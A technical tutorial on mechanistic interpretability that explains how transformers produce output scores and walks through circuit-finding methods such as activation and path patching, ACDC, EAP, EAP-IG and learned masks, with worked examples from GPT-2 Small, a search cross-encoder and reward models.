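# Finding and testing the sparse circuit behind a small transformer's output score

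## How a transformer computes an output score and what a circuit is

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, into numbers. A language model outputs one number for every token that could come next. Related models that grade or rank texts output a single number. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain these outputs by the computations inside the network. Researchers often pick one number derived from the output, called the output score, and look for a circuit, which is a small subset of the network's parts that produces the score. Experiments can test whether a given subset does this, but the results are only meaningful with clear definitions of the score, the parts, and what it means to remove a part.

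### From a prompt to logits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". The task is easy for people and for the model, and it has become the standard worked example in the field.

The network first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence. In GPT-2 Small these vectors have 768 entries. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each later step adds to it. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

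Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the stream. Attention is the only way "Mary" can influence the prediction, because the vector at the last word, "to", starts with no trace of either name. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a transformer that has no layers. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can learn is which tokens tend to follow that one.

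An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The entries of the intermediate vector are the neurons, and a typical block has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

Since every block adds its output, the vector at the end is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

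h_final = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k),

where h_0 is the embedding, k runs over the layers, and each attention term is itself the sum of its heads. The terms are not independent of one another, because a late head computes its output from whatever earlier components have added. But the last step is plain addition, and much of circuit research rests on that.

Layer norm then subtracts the average of the final vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The unembedding matrix turns the resulting vector at the last position into one number per token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Layer norm slightly complicates the additive picture. Elhage and colleagues explain that everything in it except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which can be folded into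 the neighbouring weights. The division depends on the whole vector, so removing one component also rescales the contributions of all the others.

### Forms of the output score

GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a circuit that accounted for every token's logit would have to include most of the model. Researchers therefore reduce the output to one number. The simplest choice is a single logit, here the logit for "Mary". But adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a component that raises every logit equally would look important without making "Mary" any more likely.

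The logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, removes this problem. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name over the other. GPT-2 Small ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the correct name was still only 49%, which is possible because the model also gives probability to continuations that are neither name. A circuit for the logit difference therefore explains why the model prefers Mary to John, but not necessarily why it expects a name there.

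The logit difference is also useful because it is linear in the final normalised vector. It is the dot product of that vector with one fixed direction, so each component adds or subtracts a definite amount. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to experiments that overwrite a model's internal values, recommend computing several scores and trust the logit difference most when the scores disagree. They also warn that the difference grows when the wrong answer's logit falls, so an intervention that only damages a model that was favouring the wrong answer can look like a step towards the right one.

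Probability is easier to read but distorts the contributions of components, because it depends exponentially on the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the MLP blocks behind factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. They found more of the effect at the last token of the subject's name when they measured probability than when they measured the logit difference. They also argue that measuring probability can miss components that work against the correct answer.

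All of these scores concern one or two tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole output distributions. If P is the full model's distribution over next tokens and Q that of an altered model, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)),

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise, so it penalises an altered model for doing better than the original as well as for doing worse. The price is that it also registers changes among tokens that have nothing to do with the task.

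A reward model, which developers use to grade a language model's answers during training, outputs a score directly. Instead of an unembedding matrix, it has a single vector of weights w, and the reward is r = w·h_final + b, where b is a constant. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying such models, points out that this makes the target simpler than in a language model, because it is already one number and nobody has to choose which two words to compare. Substituting the sum above for h_final splits the reward into one term per component. ArmoRM, one of the two reward models Nadaf examined, is an exception to the single vector, since it scores 19 objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. Measuring the difference in reward between a good and a bad answer takes two runs of the model on two texts, whereas a logit difference comes from a single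 run.

Ranking models in search engines have a similar design. A cross-encoder takes a query and a document together, with a special classification token in front, and a small classifier turns the final vector at that token into a relevance score. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, worked backwards from this score to the attention heads that feed it. The model can do much of the computation behind the score at other tokens. In three such rankers, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, found that signs of relevance reach the classification token only in the final layers, after a long exchange of information between query and document tokens.

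### The model as a graph, and the circuit inside it

Researchers draw the model's computation as a graph so that they can refer to parts of it. The nodes are components such as heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one component to another if the first one's output enters the second one's input. Every component takes its input from the shared residual stream, so each one has an edge to every component in later layers. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. With the embedding and the output included, its graph has roughly 11,600 edges.

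The architecture doesn't determine how finely to divide the model. GPT-2 Small also has 36,864 neurons and more than 100 million weights, any of which can serve as units. A whole head is convenient but coarse, since it may perform several functions at once. Working with edges lets an experimenter block what one head passes to another without changing the first head's effect on everything else. The finest division in common use comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), where nodes include single neurons and single channels of the residual stream, and edges are individual nonzero weights. By this count, one neuron that takes its input from one channel and adds its output to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

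The choice of unit matters even within one level of detail. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dividing up the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the vector that the block adds to the stream. They attribute the difference to the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately and so favors aligning meaningful quantities with single neurons. No such pressure applies to the entries of the output. A circuit's size is therefore hard to interpret without its unit, and a count of 26 heads can't be compared directly with a count of 200 neurons.

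A circuit is a subset of the components and connections in this graph, proposed as the part that produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the Mary-and-John task. They counted each head at each token position as a separate node, and by that count the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The complement is everything in the model outside the circuit, though in practice it covers only the kinds of component under study. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks, layer norms and embeddings in place, so they never tested the 26 heads without them.

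A mask records which components belong to the circuit. It is a list with a 1 for each component to keep and a 0 for each one to remove. If x is a component's normal output, m its entry in the mask and a some replacement value, the component passes on

m·x + (1 − m)·a.

Replacing the output in this way is ablation, and the idea is that a should carry no information about the current input. There are three usual choices for a:

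- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts.
- Resampling uses the output that the same component gives on a different input, such as the same sentence with other names.

The choice of replacement value can change whether a circuit passes a test. Zero may not be neutral, because later components may depend on the usual level of a signal. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and switched to means.

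The two central tests of a circuit are for sufficiency and necessity. A circuit is sufficient for a score if it still produces the score when the rest of the model is ablated. It is necessary if the model loses the score when the circuit is ablated and the rest is left intact. Neither property implies the other. If two heads do the same job, for instance, each may be sufficient while neither is necessary.

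The search is hard because there are too many candidates to test. Even if one considers only whole heads, GPT-2 Small has 2^144 possible masks, or about 10^43.

### Small models, and why a sparse circuit may not exist

Most of what researchers know about circuits comes from networks that are tiny by current standards. The smallest are toy models. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with zero, one and two layers and no MLP blocks, typically with 12 heads per layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a one-layer model with a 512-neuron MLP block and called the model "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Larger models have a few layers and learn from deliberately simple text, such as children's stories, or from one narrow kind of text, such as computer code. GPT-2 Small, which learned from ordinary web pages, is among the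 largest models that this report calls small.

Small models are a useful starting point partly because the algebra stays manageable. In a one-layer model without MLP blocks, the logits expand into one term for the direct path from embedding to output plus one term per head. Each head's term can be used to compute tables of which earlier tokens the head attends to most and which next tokens those make more likely. Experiments are also quick enough that a researcher can ablate all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small one by one in little time. Elhage and colleagues hoped that patterns from the simplest models would also appear in large ones. They acknowledged how far apart the two were, since GPT-3 has 96 layers and the MLP blocks they had left out hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

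A small transformer can still have a large circuit, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the model studied by Bricken and colleagues, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features (meaningful properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. These directions overlap, so features interfere with one another, but the interference does little harm if few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this when they must represent five rarely active features in two dimensions, and suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger and sparser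 ones. If that is right, the feature behind a score may be spread over hundreds of neurons that also serve other purposes. Keeping only a few of those neurons would then fail to reproduce the score, and removing all of them would disrupt much of what else the network does.

How far this applies to real language models is unsettled. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large models remains a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can become polysemantic without it, because a neuron that roughly covers two features can lower the training loss more than one that covers a single feature well. There is direct evidence that sparse circuits can exist in ordinary models. When Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is", they found that about 200 were enough to reproduce the logit difference almost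 completely. Subject–verb agreement is a simple rule, and other behaviours may need larger circuits.

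## Tracing the score by attribution and patching

The last step from the residual stream to the output score is almost linear, so the cheapest way to start looking for a circuit is to work out how much each component adds to the score. Researchers call this direct attribution. They run the model once, save the number by which the final layer norm divides, and treat it as a constant. The score then splits into a sum,

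score = Σ (d · c_i)/s + constant,

where c_i is the vector that component i added to the residual stream at the last token, s is the saved divisor, and d is the direction that the score measures. For a logit difference, d is the unembedding vector of the correct word minus that of the wrong one. For a reward model, d is the weight vector of the reward head.

Suppose a toy model has an embedding, two attention heads and one MLP block. The embedding contributes 0.2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", head A contributes 1.8, head B −0.5 and the MLP block 1.0. Head A contributes most of the total difference of 2.5, and head B reduces it.

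The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the last step. Suppose B sits in an earlier layer and A's query depends on B's output. Under direct attribution, removing B would raise the score to 3.0. But without B's output, A might attend to "John" and contribute −1.0 instead of 1.8. If nothing else changed, the score would fall by 2.3, to 0.2 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 0.2, even though B's direct contribution was negative. Fixing the divisor also leaves out the rescaling caused by removing a component, though this effect is usually smaller.

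Direct attribution is a reasonable way to find the last components in the chain, which write the answer into the residual stream. To find out what those components depend on, researchers have to intervene in the model.

### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in the information the task needs. For the Mary-and-John sentence, a suitable partner is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so neither Alice nor Bob is the right answer. Researchers call the original prompt clean and its partner corrupted. The procedure takes three runs:

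1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the score.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved value from the corrupted run. Let everything downstream recompute, and record the new score.

The difference between the two recorded scores is the component's effect. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, write it as

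effect = P(y | z = z_x) − P(y | do(z = z̃)),

where P is the score computed from the output y, z_x is the component's normal value on input x, and do(z = z̃) means that the experimenter forces the component to take the replacement value z̃. In this direction the procedure is resampling applied to one component, and researchers call it noising. In the other direction, denoising, the model runs on the corrupted prompt and the experimenter restores one clean value. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. The two can give different answers, for instance when two heads carry the same information.

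The corrupted prompt determines which components patching can detect. A component whose output is the same on both prompts has a patching effect of exactly zero, however important it is. In the example, a name should come next in both sentences, so patching won't reveal the components that make the model predict a name.

Activation patching also measures a component's whole effect, including effects that pass through later components. This corrects the main weakness of direct attribution, but we can't tell from the result whether a head adds "Mary" to the residual stream itself or influences where the head that adds it, three layers later, attends.

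### Path patching and the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues developed path patching in 2022 to make that distinction, and used it to work out how GPT-2 Small completes the Mary-and-John sentences. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), since "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 Small on its own set of prompts.

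Path patching measures the effect of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver, with the routes through other attention heads blocked:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save all outputs.
2. Run it on the clean prompt with every head frozen at its clean output, except the sender, which gets its corrupted output. MLP blocks and layer norms recompute as usual. Save the input that the receiver would get under these conditions.
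3. Run the model on the clean prompt once more, with no head frozen, and give the receiver the saved input. Everything after the receiver recomputes.

The resulting change in the logit difference is the effect of that one connection. A "direct" effect here can still pass through MLP blocks, because Wang and colleagues froze only attention heads. They averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

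Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. Only a few heads had a large effect when the final residual stream was the receiver. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counted from zero) lowered the logit difference, and corrupting 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three, which they called name movers, attend from the last word to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, they passed names directly through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

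Next they took the name movers' queries as the receiver, to find out why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". This turned up four heads in layers 7 and 8. Repeating the step with the values of those four heads led to a further group in earlier layers, and one more repetition led to the heads that feed part of that group. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
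|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", store the fact that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and pass on a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
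| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are ablated |

The algorithm finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, which is the repeated name.

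The most interesting detail is what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the name "John" itself, or it could be the place in the sentence where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Replacing the names with random ones while keeping the positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the repeated name but swapping the positions of the first two names lowered it to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. With both signals inverted, it fell to −3.16. A simple formula fits the results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

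logit difference ≈ 2.31·p + 0.99·t.

Here p is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is intact, random or inverted. The model relies mostly on the position signal, which points to a place in the sentence. Direct attribution could not have found this, because the position signal has no particular effect on any name's logit until a later head uses it.

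The account covers attention heads but leaves out the MLP blocks, which also matter. The model could still do the task after ablating any single MLP block except the first, but not after ablating all the blocks after the first. Wang and colleagues also set some of the circuit's boundaries by hand. For example, they chose the eight backup heads using a 2% cut-off on effect size, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

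### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Tracing the IOI circuit took many rounds of experiments, with a person choosing the next receiver each time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). The researcher still chooses the task, the prompts, the units and a threshold τ. Write G for the full model and H for the current candidate circuit. The algorithm then runs as follows:

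1. Start with H equal to G, and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component v, and go through the edges that enter it.
3. For each edge, form H_new by removing that edge from H, so that v receives the sender's output from the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one. All edges removed earlier stay corrupted.
4. If KL(G‖H_new) − KL(G‖H) < τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
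5. Return H after testing every edge.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On 50 IOI prompts from one template, with τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The run took eight minutes on one GPU. On a second task, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. There ACDC kept 68 edges out of about 32,000, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. (The total is higher than the 11,600 edges of the simpler graph because this version counts the inputs to each head's query, key and value separately.)

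These were good results for 2023, but they depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by how well it separated the edges of the hand-made circuit from all the others, using the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.5. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and resampling. Changing only KL divergence to logit difference gave 0.59, and changing only resampling to zero ablation gave 0.54. On two tiny transformers that the researchers had compiled from known programs, however, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zero ablation and did badly with resampling.

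ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers. When ACDC is set to keep the logit difference high, the rule in step 4 explains why. Cutting an edge from a head that lowers the score raises the score, so ACDC counts the edge as unimportant and removes it. Some circuits found this way had logit differences above 15, several times the full model's. Even with KL divergence, the negative heads appeared only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained previously undocumented heads.

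Another weakness of ACDC is its greedy search, which never reconsiders an edge, so an early removal can make a later edge look indispensable. van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, encountered this problem with a transformer that proposes mathematical formulas to fit data. A procedure that removed components one at a time gave larger circuits than a search that varied the whole mask at once, and some of its circuits failed on new formulas. Methods that learn a mask by gradient descent, such as Edge Pruning, also adjust all the edges together.

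### EAP and EAP-IG: estimating the effects from gradients

ACDC needs at least one run of the model per edge, which is slow for GPT-2 Small and prohibitive for models thousands of times larger. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the runs with an estimate. If L is the score and e the vector that passes along an edge, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

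L(e_corr) − L(e_clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

with the gradient taken at the clean value. The first factor is the change that patching would make to the edge. The second says how sensitive the score is to small changes there. A run on the clean prompt and a run on the corrupted one supply the first factor for every edge, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. The algorithm, edge attribution patching (EAP), averages the estimate over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by its absolute value and keeps the top k.

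For the graph with about 33,000 edges, ACDC needs about 33,000 forward passes for each batch of prompts, while EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes grows with the number of edges, or roughly with the square of the number of components. Syed and colleagues overstate this growth when they describe it as exponential in the number of components.

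EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, which is surprising given how rough its estimates are. Syed and colleagues compared estimated with true patching effects in a four-layer model that completes Python function documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were, on average, about double their size. For the worst outliers, the score changed quickly as the edge's value began to move towards the corrupted one and then levelled off, so the slope at the starting point overstated the total change. Estimates with such errors can still rank edges usefully. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the result further, and Syed and colleagues recommend that combination.

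The opposite error is worse for finding circuits, because it leaves out an important edge. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one word, a small change to its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the whole query could still move the attention to another word. KL divergence is an extreme case. It is at its minimum in the unaltered model, so its gradient there is exactly zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

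Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov addressed this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. The method averages the gradient over m inputs on the straight line between the two prompts:

score of edge = (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L/∂e at x_k, where x_k = x_corr + (k/m)(x_clean − x_corr).

Here x_clean and x_corr are the embeddings of the two prompts, and k runs from 1 to m. An edge whose gradient is zero at the clean prompt but large further along the path now gets a score above zero, so KL divergence can be used as the metric. This takes about m times as much compute as EAP, but still far less than ACDC. The scores are still approximate, and the inputs between the two prompts don't correspond to real text.

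The choice of method can determine whether a circuit works. On subject–verb agreement, circuits of about 250 edges found by EAP-IG and by true activation patching reproduced the model's behaviour well, but an EAP circuit of the same size did not, probably because it lacked a single edge from the input to the first MLP block. On IOI, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found components had a faithfulness score of 0%, where 100% matches the full model. This undermines the benchmark that favoured EAP over ACDC, because a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail to produce the model's output score.

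As of 2026, EAP-IG is the strongest of these methods on average. Makou and colleagues report that a version of it leads on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for circuit-finding methods. They also cite evidence that gradient-based scores vary a lot between inputs, so a ranking from a few prompts is unreliable.

EAP and EAP-IG also score each edge separately and keep the top k, even though the effects of edges don't simply add up. Better gradients would not remove this limitation. Van Breda and Acar tested this selection method with true patching effects instead of estimates. They measured how much each component of their formula-writing model mattered on its own, ablated everything, and restored the components in order of importance. With mean ablation on the task of producing a sine, restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the model needed nearly all its components to recover. (They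 call the method direct logit attribution, but it is single-component patching, not the sum from the start of this section.) Their model may be an unusually hard case, since even their best circuits contained 40% to 78% of its components.

### A relevance score in a search model

All of these methods also work for models that output a single number. Lu and colleagues found the most complete circuit for such a score by applying path patching to a 12-layer MiniLM cross-encoder.

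Lu and colleagues suspected that the cross-encoder had learned something similar to BM25, a formula search engines have long used, but with near-synonyms counting as partial matches. For each word in the query, BM25 counts how often the word occurs in the document, with diminishing returns for repeats and a correction for the document's length. It multiplies the result by the word's inverse document frequency (IDF), which is higher for rare words, and adds up the products.

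For the patching experiments they needed pairs of documents that differ only in the relevant signal. They took a document such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and appended either the query word "Quebec" or a related word such as "Toronto". Then they patched from each head to the score and worked backwards, as in the IOI study. They found three groups of heads:

- Thirteen matching heads in layers 0 to 8 attend from query words to identical or similar words in the document.
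- Two heads in layers 8 and 9 spread the match information of the rarer query words across the whole query.
- Four scoring heads in layer 10 collect the information at the classification token.

The same four scoring heads were the most important for both exact and approximate matches, and the importance of all heads was almost perfectly correlated between the two cases (0.9996). In three of the four, query words with higher IDF tended to receive more attention (correlations between 0.78 and 0.88), while the fourth attended mostly to common words.

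Some of the evidence for causation is good. When Lu and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 13 matching heads with their means, the average score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. They also found a direction in the embedding matrix that correlates with IDF at −0.71, and edited it. Making the model treat a word as rarer generally raised the scores of documents that repeat the word, and making it treat the word as more common lowered them, though the trend reversed somewhat for very large edits.

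The claim that the scoring heads compute a sum like BM25's has weaker support. Lu and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the model's score from the attention of the matching heads and the IDF direction. Across 12 document collections, its predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25 itself. But they fitted a separate regression for each query length, and a good fit shows only that these quantities carry most of the information in the score. The model could combine them in some other way. They also left the MLP blocks out of the analysis and don't report running the 19 heads alone with the rest of the model ablated, which would directly test whether those heads are sufficient.

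### A reward score, and where the methods disagree

Nadaf offers the clearest comparison of direct attribution with patching on a scalar output. The reward-lens library splits a reward into one term per attention or MLP block. It can also patch the same blocks, using a good answer as the clean text and a bad answer to the same question as the corrupted text. Nadaf ran both methods on two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which each have eight billion parameters and 32 layers, and therefore 64 blocks.

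Direct attribution pointed to the end of the network. The last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers, in both models and for every quality that Nadaf reports (helpfulness, safety and correctness). Patching pointed elsewhere. For one pair of answers on helpfulness, these were the top three blocks in Skywork by each method:

| Rank | Direct attribution | Patching |
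|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31: 5.60 | MLP 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP 30: 1.90 | MLP 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP 29: 0.91 | Attention 0: 6.09 |

Across all 64 blocks, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, so a block's direct contribution barely predicted how much the reward depended on it. These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model, one for each quality, because patching all the blocks for one pair took about half an hour. Direct attribution took about ten seconds.

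Nadaf explains this by redundancy, arguing that later computation can't make up for a damaged early layer, whereas other paths can compensate for a late block. The claim about early layers is convincing, and it is the toy example of heads A and B on a larger scale. The claim about late blocks can't be right for MLP 31, because no block comes after it to compensate. Apart from the final normalisation, patching this block changes the reward by exactly the difference between what it adds for the good answer and what it adds for the bad one. If the patching effect is close to zero, the block probably adds about the same amount to both answers, so it would contribute a lot to the size of the reward but very little to the preference between them.

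The large effects in the early layers also need careful interpretation. On average, Skywork's rewards for the good and bad answers on helpfulness differed by 6.4. If the output of MLP 0 carried all the relevant information, replacing it entirely would turn one answer's reward into the other's, a change of about 6.4. A change of 30 suggests that mixing the two texts put the model into a state that neither text would produce. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using prompts that differ only in the names. Two free-form answers differ in nearly every word, so a large patching effect may show only that the later layers need a coherent input.

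## Learning a mask that preserves the score

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG evaluate edges one at a time. Researchers can instead optimise the whole mask at once. They freeze the model's weights, attach a trainable number to every component, and adjust these numbers by gradient descent until the model does the task with as few components as possible.

For a mask m over N components, the objective is

minimise L(m) + λ · Σ m_i, where each m_i is 0 or 1.

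L(m), the task loss, measures how badly the masked model does. The sum counts the components that remain, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, a component is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the task loss by more than 0.01. As before, the mask value sets the mix of a component's normal output and its replacement value.

Gradient descent can't minimise this directly, because it works by small changes and m_i can only be 0 or 1. Letting m_i take any value in between doesn't solve the problem. A component with a mask value of 0.1 still passes on a tenth of its signal, which later components may amplify, so the result can be a mask full of small values that stops working when they are rounded to zero. Researchers use three techniques to address this.

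### Making a yes-or-no mask trainable

The hard concrete distribution makes the mask random during training. It comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, who used it to shrink networks while training them. Each component has one trainable parameter θ. To get its mask value z, draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + θ)/β),

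z = min(1, max(0, 1.2·s − 0.1)).

σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is a temperature, with lower values pushing s towards 0 or 1. The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so z is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With θ = 0 and β = 0.5, any u below about 0.23 gives z = 0 and any u above 0.77 gives z = 1, while u = 0.7 gives z = 0.91.

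All the randomness is in u. For a fixed u, z is a differentiable function of θ except at the two cut-offs, so the gradient of the task loss can reach θ. The count of components also becomes differentiable, because the probability that z is not zero has a simple formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(θ − β·log(0.1/1.1)).

The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities. In the example the probability is 0.77, and lowering θ to −3 would reduce it to 0.14. One drawback is that a draw of exactly 0 or 1 gives no gradient from the task loss, so the task loss can adjust θ only through the other draws.

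Continuous sparsification removes the randomness. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, set

m = σ(k·θ)

and raise k exponentially during training, starting from 1. At k = 1, parameters of 0.5 and −0.5 give mask values of 0.62 and 0.38. At k = 10 they give 0.99 and 0.01. After training, every component with a positive θ gets a 1 and every other component gets a 0. The schedule matters, because once k is large the sigmoid is almost flat at most values of θ and the mask can hardly change.

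Savarese and colleagues argue that sampling masks makes the output vary between runs and makes the model during training differ from the model afterwards. Their method did better than sampling in their experiments, but they were pruning image classifiers and training the weights together with the mask. *Break It Down* (2023) applied the technique to frozen models to reveal existing structure. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) also keeps the model frozen, but trains the mask for an intermediate quantity that the model may compute instead of for the output score.

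The straight-through estimator uses an approximate gradient in the backward pass so that the mask can stay at exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. A hard threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass treats it as the identity function, which has a slope of one. The resulting gradient is biased, though it has the right sign for a single layer of thresholds. With more layers, even the sign can be wrong.

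### One training step and the final rounding

Edge Pruning, a method from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, uses the hard concrete distribution. On the Mary-and-John task, one step of training goes as follows:

1. Run the unmasked model on 32 clean prompts and their corrupted partners. Save its output distributions on the clean prompts and every component's output on the corrupted ones.
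2. Draw a u for each edge and compute its mask value z from θ.
3. Run the model on the clean prompts with the mask in place. Each component receives the sum of z·y + (1 − z)·ỹ over its incoming edges, where y is the sender's current output and ỹ its saved output from the corrupted prompt.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and the masked model's, and add the penalty for the number of edges.
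5. Backpropagate to the θ values and update them. The model's own weights don't change.

In step 5, the derivative of the loss with respect to one edge's z is (y − ỹ) · ∂L/∂e, where e is the vector that arrives along the edge. When every mask value is 1, this is the EAP estimate with the opposite sign. EAP computes it once, in the intact model, while mask training recomputes it thousands of times with other edges partly or wholly absent. If two heads do the same job, the gradient for one grows once the other is gone, which a single calculation in the intact model can't show. The random draws also move the model away from the point where KL divergence has zero gradient and EAP fails.

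Edge Pruning repeats the step 3,000 times on GPT-2 Small. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target for the fraction of edges to remove and raise it gradually over the first 2,500 steps, letting the strength of the penalty adjust to meet the target instead of fixing λ. They also added a second set of masks that switch off whole components, because high sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone.

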